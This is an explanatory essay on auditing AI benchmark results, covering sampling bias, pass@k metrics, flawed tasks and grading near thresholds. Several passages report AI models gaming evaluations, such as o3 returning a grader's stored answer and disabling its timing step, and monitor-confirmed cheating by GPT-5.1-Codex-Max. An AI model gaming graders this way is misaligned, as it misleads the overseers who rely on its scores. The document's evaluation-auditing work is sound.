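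One high-variance task, from the forum software NodeBB, had contradictory instructions. The required change broke a unit test, but the instructions said not to alter any unit tests. Three models kept patching the code, testing it and returning to the instructions. In a passing attempt, the model broke the same test but kept its change. This suggests that the outcome depended on how a model handled the contradiction, though someone who read only the failures might have blamed the models' coding ability. Evaluators could check this by correcting the instructions and running the task again.

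### Why one pair doesn't prove a cause

A pass and a failure always differ somewhere, whether or not the difference affected the result. Suppose readers could notice 40 independent details, each present in half of all attempts regardless of the result. One pass and one failure would differ on about 20 of them. If readers compared five passes with five failures, a given detail would separate the two groups perfectly only once in 512 cases, and the chance that at least one of the 40 would do so is about 8%. A reader who suspects a cause should therefore look for it in the other attempts at the same task.

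It is risky to blame a failure on an early step in one transcript. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to predict from the first part of an attempt whether it would succeed. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors ranked the pass above the failure in about 50% of matched pairs, no better than chance. By the end of the attempts, a comparison of the model's edits with the correct fix ranked the pass higher in 62% of pairs, with ties counted as half. The predictors may have missed subtle signs that a careful reader would catch.

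An example in Bjarnason and colleagues has this weakness. Two attempts to add a method to Django, a web framework, were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and passed. The researchers describe this early difference as the start of a cascade, but the failing attempt also found the right file. It failed because it inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the syntax. We can't tell from one pair whether a wider search would have prevented that.

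To test a suspected cause, evaluators can restore the environment to the point where the attempts diverged and let the model continue ten times from each branch. If one branch passes eight times and the other twice, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Detecting small effects takes far more attempts. Mahmud and colleagues ran each task 20 times on the original code and 20 times on rewritten versions, but on a single task they could distinguish a difference from chance only if it was at least roughly 25 percentage points.

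### How the reported metric affects what to read

The three main summaries of repeated attempts are the average pass rate, the share of tasks with at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@*k*), and the share where all *k* attempts succeed (pass^*k*). For one task with pass rate *p* and independent attempts, their expected values are *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and *p*^*k*.

| Pass rate on the task | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
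|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds can give a much higher score than requiring every attempt to succeed. Across the 107 planning and optimisation tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), one model solved 44% at least once in three attempts but only 13% all three times. The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. In *AeroCopilotBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a slightly higher average success rate than Qwen3.7-Max (59.4% against 58.9%), but Qwen solved 50.7% of the tasks in all three attempts and Gemini solved 42.5%.

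If a task's score is its average pass rate over ten attempts, one wrong grade changes the score by a tenth. But some metrics count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, as in UK AISI's figure of 55% for cybersecurity tasks. One false pass can then make a failed task count as solved, so readers should check any pass that is the only one for its task. They should also check whether the model guessed, because a model guessing among four options has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

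If the metric requires success on every attempt, as on τ-Bench Airline, one crash or grading error can lose the model credit for a task that it otherwise always solves. Readers should then start with failed attempts at tasks where every other attempt succeeded.

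## Reading the highest and lowest scores

A task with a wrong answer key usually appears at the bottom of the scale, because every model scores zero on it. Faults that help a model tend to appear at the top, because a model that exploits the grader can score higher than any honest attempt could.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. Ten are broken, so no model can pass them, and another 15 are too hard for any current model. Broken tasks make up 5% of the benchmark but 40% of the 25 tasks on which every model scores zero. An evaluator who examines five of those 25 can expect to find two broken tasks, while five drawn from the whole benchmark would usually include none.

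### Tasks that every model fails

The share of zeros caused by faults varies widely. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. On 695 of them, every model was wrong, and people who checked those questions found that 27.8% were defective. Some had a wrong reference answer, some were ambiguous, and some had a grader that couldn't recognise a correct answer. The rest were apparently just hard.

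*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found a much higher share. The researchers tested 114 models on 20,986 multiple-choice items, most of which offered two answers. On 27 items, every generative model disagreed with the reference answer. The researchers read all 27 and classed 22 as mislabelled and five as a matter of taste, so none was merely hard. One item asked for a sorting algorithm in a particular programming language, and the reference answer was a single sentence with no code.

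Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 12 models guessed independently between two answers, all 12 would be wrong on only about one question in 4,000. On a hard question with no answer options, they would nearly always all be wrong. A unanimous failure is therefore strong evidence that a two-option question is faulty, but much weaker evidence of a fault in an open-ended task, such as repairing a program.

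For open-ended tasks, evaluators can start by running the reference solution, as *Veritas* (2026) describes for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on another ten. The researchers classed these as staging failures, so the fault may lie in their set-up rather than in the benchmark, but either would lower a model's score.

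### Results that are extreme relative to expectation

A score in the middle of the range can still be surprising for a particular model or task. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound task. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong, and the grader may be rejecting correct answers, which stronger models find more often.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give a mathematical version of this argument. If a benchmark's total score contains all the benchmark's information about a model's ability, results on each question must correlate positively with the total. They used these correlations and related statistics to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions they checked. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before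 the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards, although only about 5% of the questions were invalid.

A sound question can break the rule if it needs a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. The rule also can't detect a question that every model fails, because a correlation can't be calculated without variation, so evaluators must list those questions separately. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) adds that some common statistics ignore the direction of a relationship, and the direction is what matters here.

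Land and Bikel built a more elaborate test. They assumed that the chance of a model agreeing with the reference answer follows the curve

chance = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *a* is how sharply the chance changes with ability. For positive *a*, the chance approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones. They fitted the curve twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0, and flagged the item if the second version fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, according to a language model that compared the arguments for each answer.

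A much simpler rule did almost as well. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how often the ten strongest models got them wrong, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The figure was 73.5% when they counted errors by all models equally. Evaluators with little time should therefore start with the tasks their best models fail.

One strong model losing to one weak model is poor evidence of a fault. Suppose the stronger model passes a task 70% of the time and the weaker one 50%. With one attempt each, the weaker model passes and the stronger one fails 15% of the time. With five attempts each, the weaker model still gets more passes about 16% of the time, partly because ties become less common. The curve-fitting test also needs many models. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to seven, the test's precision on the top 100 items fell from 98% to 71%.

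Even a consistent reversal can occur on a sound question, if weaker models guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel think this happened on six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, although they assumed its answer key was correct.

Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading transcripts from models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones, if evaluators have independent information about difficulty. A model's time horizon gives a rough estimate of how likely it is to pass a task of a given length. For a model with a two-hour horizon and *b* equal to 1 in the time-horizon formula, the odds of passing a 16-hour task are 2/16, a chance of about 11%. One pass in five attempts would be unremarkable. If the attempts were independent, all five would pass about once in 59,000 cases. The real chance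 is higher because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but such a result still deserves a close look.

Successes that took very few steps can point to a shortcut, but some tasks need few steps. In the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, *Veritas* identifies 24 tasks where the reference solution makes no change to the database. If the grader only compares the final database with the expected one, a model that correctly refuses a customer's request gets the same score as a model that does nothing. Evaluators can test for this by submitting an attempt that does nothing and checking that it fails. In the same study, such attempts failed on all 72 command-line and science tasks that remained after the staging failures.

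### The τ-Bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues used extreme results to find the faults in τ-Bench Airline. In results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, they looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all models, which means at most three successes in 65 attempts (five per model). They also looked for tasks that more capable models failed relatively more often.

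These tasks helped them to write and refine a rubric for separating benchmark faults from model errors. The rubric first asks whether the model followed the airline's policy, then whether it reasonably did what the customer wanted. Only if the answer to both is yes does it ask whether the answer key, the database or the instructions explain the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to all 50 tasks before the researchers checked them by hand. The 25 flawed tasks had these faults:

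| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key contradicts the airline's policy | 9 | The key awards a compensation certificate to a customer who hasn't changed or cancelled a flight, as the policy requires |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The instructions don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

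The researchers agreed with only 66% of GPT-5's 35 flags and 73% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33, so the manual check mattered. But GPT-5 missed only two of the 25 flawed tasks and Claude missed only one, so both models worked well as a first filter.

Hiding the grader's result from the two judges can't have achieved much, because the rubric in the paper's appendix applies only to failed attempts. The audit therefore looked only for false failures and could only raise the models' scores.

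Without these tasks, the average score for passing all five attempts was 40.0% instead of 20.8%. If *x* is the average on the removed tasks, then

(25 × 40.0 + 25 × *x*) / 50 = 20.8

so *x* is 1.6%. That doesn't mean that nearly every attempt at these tasks failed. A model that passes a task 44% of the time will pass five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time, so the average success rate for single attempts could have been as high as 44%. Some of the flawed tasks may have been quite passable, for example when the model happened to interpret an ambiguous request as the answer key did.

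Dropping tasks that models fail always raises their scores. Removing any 25 tasks with an average score of 1.6% would have produced the same 40.0%, even if the tasks had been sound but very hard. The rise is therefore not evidence that the tasks were flawed. That evidence has to come from the transcripts, the policy and the answer keys.

In this case that evidence is fairly good. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Both flagged the same 20 tasks as flawed. Removing only those 20 would leave 30 tasks with an average score between 33.3% and 34.7%, so most of the increase remains under this stricter standard for removal.

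Removing tasks also changes what a benchmark measures. Several of the flawed airline tasks involve cancellations, so removing them leaves fewer tests of how models handle cancellations. Repairing and rerunning the tasks avoids this problem. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the benchmark's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026.

### Implausibly high scores

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search that began with anomalously high scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR read the transcripts for those scores by hand. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. The program found the stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step the grader needed to measure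 the running time, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

Evaluators can sometimes work out in advance which scores are impossible. If a program has to read 1 GB of data on hardware that reads 2,000 GB a second, it needs at least 0.5 milliseconds. If the grader records 0.01 milliseconds, either the program didn't read all the data or the timing is wrong. Without such a limit, telling a clever optimisation from a trick can take specialist knowledge, and METR found that most of the attempts its search flagged were false alarms.

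METR used the high scores to identify three families of related tasks. It then read every o3 attempt in those families and found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored highly. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is a good way to discover a loophole, but it gives little information about how often a model tries to use it.

This approach doesn't work when scores have a ceiling. In METR's HCAST collection, many tasks are scored pass or fail and no score can exceed 1, so successful cheating looks the same as honest success. METR instead used another model to flag suspicious attempts and had people review them. It found cheating, successful or not, in 0.7% of o3's attempts. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, possibly because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

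METR also compared checking high scores with using a monitoring model on RE-Bench attempts by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking high scores found three cases of cheating and the monitoring model found four, with two cases in common. If the two methods missed cases independently, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR knew about. The counts are small, and the total could easily be higher because both methods probably miss the subtlest cases.

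### Passes on nearly impossible tasks

Where scores have a ceiling, evaluators can look for passes that an honest model would be unlikely to get. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. In one, from Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that it was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django introduced it in version 4.1.

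This suggested contamination, meaning the model had seen material about the task during training. OpenAI investigated by having GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

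These results show that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark, but memory may not explain all 31 passes. Some of the tasks may have been merely very hard, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Readers can check each transcript for names or details that the model couldn't have found in the task or worked out from the code.

Mislabelled questions can expose contamination in a similar way. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with the reference labels on 78% of items flagged as mislabelled in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. The Skywork model may have seen the benchmark labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Evaluators who find a faulty task could therefore remove it from the score but keep running it as a check for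 contamination.

Contamination can also come from the software around a model. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

### Regression to the mean

Some extreme scores are due to luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks and attempts each task five times. The chance of failing all five attempts is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so about three tasks will score 0 out of 5. Nothing is wrong with those tasks, and if the evaluators run them again, the model will pass an average of 2.5 attempts out of 5. About three other tasks will get perfect scores, and those will fall to the same average when rerun. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

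Evaluators can easily mistake this for a successful repair. If they rewrite the instructions for the three tasks that scored zero and run them again, the model will pass about seven or eight of the 15 new attempts, even if the new instructions make no difference. To measure the effect of a repair, they should run new attempts with both the old and the new instructions.

How far scores regress depends on how much the tasks differ. In this example they are all equally hard, so every zero is luck. The software tasks in the previous section differed far more. Using the beta distribution from that section, with *a* and *b* both 1/6, the expected pass rate for a task that scored 0 out of 5 is

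(0 + 1/6) / (5 + 1/3) ≈ 0.03

On average, the model would pass only about 3% of new attempts at a task it scored zero on, so nearly all the zeros reflect a property of the task or the model rather than chance.

Combining results from several models also makes luck a less likely explanation for a low score. A model that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five attempts in a row. If 13 such models each make five attempts, the chance of three or fewer passes in 65 is only about 0.04%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the tasks that fell below 5% in the airline audit.

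### Why extreme scores don't describe typical behaviour

As with OpenAI's audit of hard tasks, the error rate among extreme results does not represent the whole evaluation. Land and Bikel's test flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they applied it to. About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. That is roughly 710 flawed items among those flagged and 550 among the rest, together 6.6% of all items. An evaluator who took 81% as the benchmark's error rate would overstate it about twelvefold.

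Yet an evaluator who repaired only the flagged items would leave more than 40% of the flawed ones uncorrected. Checking only the questions that every model fails would also miss many defects. Yuan and colleagues eventually confirmed 1,569 defective questions, but only about 193 of them, or one in eight, were among the 695 that every model failed.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, has this limit. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but the grader scored as zero. The paper calls this an efficient way to find errors, but states that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured" and that measuring it would take a random audit.

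## Reading results close to a threshold

Extreme scores can point to serious faults, but close to a threshold even a tiny error can change the verdict. This applies to a single attempt that scores near the pass mark and to a model whose overall result is near a decision threshold.

### Attempts near the pass mark

Suppose a language model judge scores reports from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.70. When the judge scores the same report repeatedly, its scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If their average is the score the report deserves, and the variation follows a normal distribution, a report that deserves a score *s* fails with probability

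Φ((0.70 − *s*) / 0.05)

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A report that deserves 0.72 should pass, but it fails about 34% of the time. One that deserves 0.80 fails only about 2% of the time.

| Score the report deserves | Wrong verdict with one grading | Wrong verdict with the average of four gradings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 42% | 34% |
| 0.72 | 34% | 21% |
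| 0.75 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 2% | under 0.01% |

The same percentages apply to reports that deserve 0.69, 0.68, 0.65 and 0.60, except that the wrong verdict is a pass. Averaging doesn't help if the judge is consistently too strict or misinterprets the rubric. Someone has to compare the work with the rubric to find out whether the judge is making either mistake.

A sensible range to read is within two standard deviations of the pass mark, here from 0.60 to 0.80. Outside that range, random variation in the scores rarely changes whether a transcript passes, although other grading errors still can.

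Graders that report only pass or fail often apply a threshold too, such as a time limit or a range of acceptable numbers. If the limit is ten seconds, a program that takes 10.1 seconds gets the same "fail" as one that never finishes. Evaluators can identify near misses only if the grader also records the time.

### The narrow answer ranges in CORE-Bench

Kirgis and colleagues wrote that CORE-Bench underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17% because its answer ranges were too strict. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the benchmark team's own account (Kapoor, 2025), shows that the difference was 17 percentage points and that strict ranges were only one of the causes.

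The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval based on those runs. The usual formula for such an interval, with three runs of mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, is

*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ *m* ± 5*s*

Runs that gave 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 would produce a range from 0.77 to 0.87. But if a program gives exactly the same result every time, *s* is zero and the range has no width, so an answer that differs in a late decimal place because another machine rounds differently counts as wrong.

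Other tasks were so loosely specified that the grader rejected valid interpretations. The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a task that depended on a dataset no longer online. Accuracy on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard rose from 77.8% to 95.5%, which correspond to 35 passes in 45 tasks and 42 in 44. Eight new passes would have made 43, so Opus 4.5 had apparently already passed either one of the eight tasks or the removed one.

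Kapoor explains that many of these errors had gone unnoticed because weaker models rarely got close enough to trigger them. When the team built the benchmark, the best accuracy was around 20%. Opus 4.5 often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the expected one, and the grader marked it wrong. He concludes that people need to check the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand.

That is good advice for finding false failures, but his account doesn't mention anyone rereading the 35 passes. Kirgis and colleagues list a shortcut in which agents reproduced figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts, which would be a false pass on a benchmark about reproducing results. The leaderboard gives a manually checked score only for its top entry, Opus 4.5. Opus leads the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 33 points when its checked score is compared with Sonnet's automatic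 score, but by only 16 when both scores are automatic.

The regrading also took the model past 80%, the threshold at which the team had planned to open a private set of test papers. Before the regrading, the model had passed 35 of 45 tasks, one short of that level. Afterwards it had 42 passes, and at least seven of them would have to be false to bring the score back below 80%. Because the check was one-sided, the exact score is in some doubt, but the decision to open the new test set was probably right.

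### Rereading only one side of the mark

Suppose an evaluation has 400 attempts, of which 200 pass. Forty of the failures are just below the pass mark and 40 of the passes are just above it, and a quarter of each of these two groups has the wrong grade.

| What the evaluators reread | Corrections | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 50% |
| The 40 near failures | 10 failures become passes | 52.5% |
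| The 40 near passes | 10 passes become failures | 47.5% |
| Both groups | 10 corrections in each direction | 50% |

As with passes and failures in general, correcting errors on only one side of the threshold gives the wrong pass rate, even if every correction is right. The two sides have the same number of errors in this example, but they may not in other cases, and the only way to find out is to check both.

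One-sided rereading is worse still if the second verdict is as noisy as the first. Take a report that deserves 0.68 and should fail. It passes the first grading 34% of the time. If only failures get a second grading, with the second verdict final, the report passes

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 0.57

of the time. A piece of work that should fail now usually passes, because it got two chances. If near passes also had a second grading, the report would pass 34% of the time, as before. Evaluators who let models or developers appeal against failures should therefore subject a matching set of passes to the same procedure.

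### Overall results near a decision threshold

If a model passes 48 of 100 tasks and the decision threshold is 50, regrading two failures as passes is enough to change the verdict. Those two attempts may have scored well below the pass mark, so evaluators shouldn't read only the near misses.

Suppose that each of the 52 failures and 48 passes has an independent 5% chance of being graded wrongly. On average, there will be 2.6 false failures and 2.4 false passes, so correcting every error would give about 48 passes. But evaluators who read only the failures, and correct every error they find, will reach 50 or more passes about 74% of the time, compared with about 27% if they read all 100 transcripts.

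The evaluators in this example would obviously be tempted to stop after the second false failure. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that hopes to avoid extra safeguards may instead be tempted to look for false passes.

Even correct grading may not show whether the model is above or below the threshold. If the 100 tasks are a sample of a wider kind of work, a result of 48% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Reading the transcripts can confirm that the model passed 48 of these tasks, but evaluators would need more tasks to show that it would pass fewer than half of all similar tasks.

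### Why a few tasks can move a time horizon

A time horizon can be much more sensitive to wrong grades than a pass rate, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. One reason is that there may be few tasks near the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model nearly always passes short tasks and nearly always fails very long ones, and only ten tasks, each about eight hours long, are in doubt. If it passes five of them, its odds of success at eight hours are 1 and its horizon is eight hours. If the evaluators regrade one failure as a pass, the odds become 6/4 = 1.5 and, with *b* equal to 1 in the time-horizon formula, the horizon rises to 12 hours. With 40 such tasks, a change from 20 passes to 21 would raise it only to about 8.8 hours.

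Real curves can be flatter than this. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and in its figures the model completes tasks of about 70 minutes 80% of the time. Together these imply a *b* of roughly 0.6. At that slope, regrading the task in the example would raise the horizon from eight hours to nearly 16.

Tasks with a nearly certain outcome provide little information about the curve's position. In the logistic model, the information an attempt provides about the horizon is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the within-task variance from the section on mixed tasks. An attempt with a 2% chance of success therefore provides about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

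Unexpected failures on easy tasks still matter because they can raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The original failures had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks, where there was little data to constrain it. Correcting a false failure can therefore lower a time horizon, even though it can never lower a pass rate. Evaluators should refit the curve after each round of corrections instead of guessing which way the estimate will move.

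Tasks near a model's horizon are also a good stratum to read, although few of them have a success rate close to 50%. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a sample of them gives readers all three kinds of result to check.

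### METR's changes to its tasks

Critics pointed out in 2025 that METR's set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models' horizons then fell. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, ahead of any choice in the analysis. Its set of about 230 tasks has to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

A few tasks can change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks with public descriptions and solutions, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was the model's strong results on RE-Bench, which supplies only five tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

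Expanding the task set in January 2026 helped, because it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. According to METR, the upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimated times for the rest.

The new tasks also changed some of the estimates themselves. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. If a safety rule had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it even though the model had not changed.

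Models soon caught up with the larger task set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The longer tasks give the curve more data at the top of the range, but open-ended tasks are harder to score consistently, so they can bring back the problem of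 noisy grades near the pass mark.

Better grading can't remove all the uncertainty about which side of a threshold a model is on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A decision based on the trend is therefore much safer than one that depends on whether a model's horizon is eight hours or ten.

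The position of the threshold on the scale matters too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. A threshold between those lengths would separate models with almost the same ability.

### METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published an unusually detailed account of how regrading affected a safety verdict. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within the next six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by acquiring resources and keeping themselves running without human control.

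METR ran an automatic monitor over 385 attempts to find false passes. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of those as cheating. METR rescored the 14 as failures, which cut the time horizon by more than a quarter, although they made up only about 4% of the attempts.

To find false failures, METR staff read many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model. They identified seven faulty tasks, which either assumed tools that the model didn't have or had ambiguous instructions. METR recalculated the horizon without them:

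| Treatment of cheating | Faulty tasks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as success | Kept | 3 h 48 min |
| Count as failure (METR's main result) | Kept | 2 h 42 min |
| Count as failure | Removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Count as success | Removed | 5 h 15 min |

METR called the search for faulty tasks "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs, and it kept the lower figure as its main result. When it removed the same seven tasks from GPT-5's results, GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without distorting the comparison between them. Anyone who corrects one model's score near a threshold should run this check on the models they compare it with.

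METR decided that none of these corrections changed its verdict of low risk. Whether that was right depends on how far the model was from the threshold, but METR didn't give the horizon at which its verdict would change. It argued only that even a 20-hour horizon would be too low for either danger. It projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, based on past trends.

A rough calculation suggests that the margin was smaller than the measured horizons imply. If the worst case rose in proportion to the starting estimate, removing the faulty tasks would raise it to about 17 hours, still below 20. Also counting the cheating as success would raise it to about 26 hours. METR had good reason not to count the cheating, since it considered all 14 cases unambiguous. The projection also might not rise in proportion, because the same corrections would change the older models' horizons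 and therefore the growth rate. But the example shows why evaluators should apply a correction to the figure they compare with the threshold, as well as to the raw measurement.

Sometimes the evidence is too ambiguous to show whether a result crosses a threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence its staff saw had "multiple plausible interpretations". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central estimate as a doubling in the rate of progress, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a threshold were set anywhere in that interval, the evidence couldn't establish whether progress had crossed it. Outsiders can't reinterpret the evidence themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

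### Fixing the review band in advance

The best protection against one-sided reading is to decide what to read before anyone knows the result. Evaluators can write down a short plan that covers:

- the decision threshold, and how close an overall result has to be to trigger a review
- the band around the pass mark, with the same width on both sides
- how many transcripts readers will check above and below the mark, and how they will draw them
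- what counts as a wrong grade, and who decides when readers disagree
- what will happen if the result is still too close to call.

The expected error rate can determine when a review is necessary. In the example with 100 tasks and an error rate of 5% among both passes and failures, false failures and false passes partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the net change is

√(52 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 48 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2 tasks

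Two standard deviations are about four tasks, so any result from 46 to 54 should trigger a review. If there are 100 transcripts, reviewers can read them all. In a larger evaluation, they can take random samples from both sides and continue until they have read the planned number, even if the verdict appears to change halfway through.

Equal bands don't require equal amounts of reading, as long as the evaluators weight the results. If they find an important fault outside the band, such as a broken tool that affected dozens of attempts, they should correct for it on both sides and publish the score with and without that correction.

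Evaluators are most likely to leave out the last item in the plan, which is what to do if a result is still close to the threshold after the review. They can run more tasks, or they can act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The second option makes sense when a wrong "safe" verdict would do much more harm than unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic planned something similar for its safety levels, which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the company expected to treat future models in practice as ASL-4, one of the higher levels, for their ability to act autonomously. A rule like this also weakens the incentive to search for two more false passes, because getting just under the threshold no longer changes what the company has to do.

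## Estimating error rates and a corrected score from the sample

Evaluators deliberately read some kinds of transcripts at higher rates than others, so if they add up their counts as though the sample were random, they get the wrong error rate and possibly the wrong score.

Suppose a grader passed 300 of an evaluation's 1,000 attempts and failed the other 700. The evaluators read 50 passes and 50 failures, each drawn at random. They find that ten of the passes are false, and that in two of the failures the grader rejected acceptable work. That makes 12 errors in 100 transcripts, a raw error rate of 12%.

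But the evaluators read one in six of the passes and only one in 14 of the failures. Each pass they read therefore stands for six attempts and each failure for 14, so the weighted error rate is

(10 × 6 + 2 × 14) / 1000 = 88/1000 = 8.8%

The raw rate depends on how the evaluators divided their reading. If 20% of the passes and 4% of the failures are wrong, 100 readings would on average give these results:

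| Passes read | Failures read | Raw error rate | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 30 | 70 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 50 | 12.0% | 8.8% |
| 80 | 20 | 16.8% | 8.8% |

The raw rate is right only when the sample has the same mix of passes and failures as the evaluation.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule in 1952. To estimate a total, they divided each sampled value by its inclusion probability and added up the results:

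estimated total = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if transcript *i* has the wrong grade and 0 if it doesn't, and *π*ᵢ is the transcript's inclusion probability. A transcript with an inclusion probability of one in six is sampled a sixth of the time and counts six times when it is, so on average it counts once. This holds for any mix of inclusion probabilities, as long as none is zero. Fogliato and colleagues used the same estimator to measure the accuracy of image classifiers.

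The rule also covers overlapping groups, where one failure might have a weight of 3.6 and another a weight of 5. The weights in the sample then rarely add up to exactly 1,000. Evaluators can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000, which usually gives a steadier estimate.

### The corrected pass rate

The same weights give a corrected pass rate. The ten false passes stand for 60 attempts that should have failed, and the two false failures stand for 28 that should have passed:

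(300 − 60 + 28) / 1000 = 26.8%

Regrading only the 12 attempts that the readers caught would be a mistake, because the resulting score of 292 passes, or 29.2%, would still include the errors in the 900 unread transcripts.

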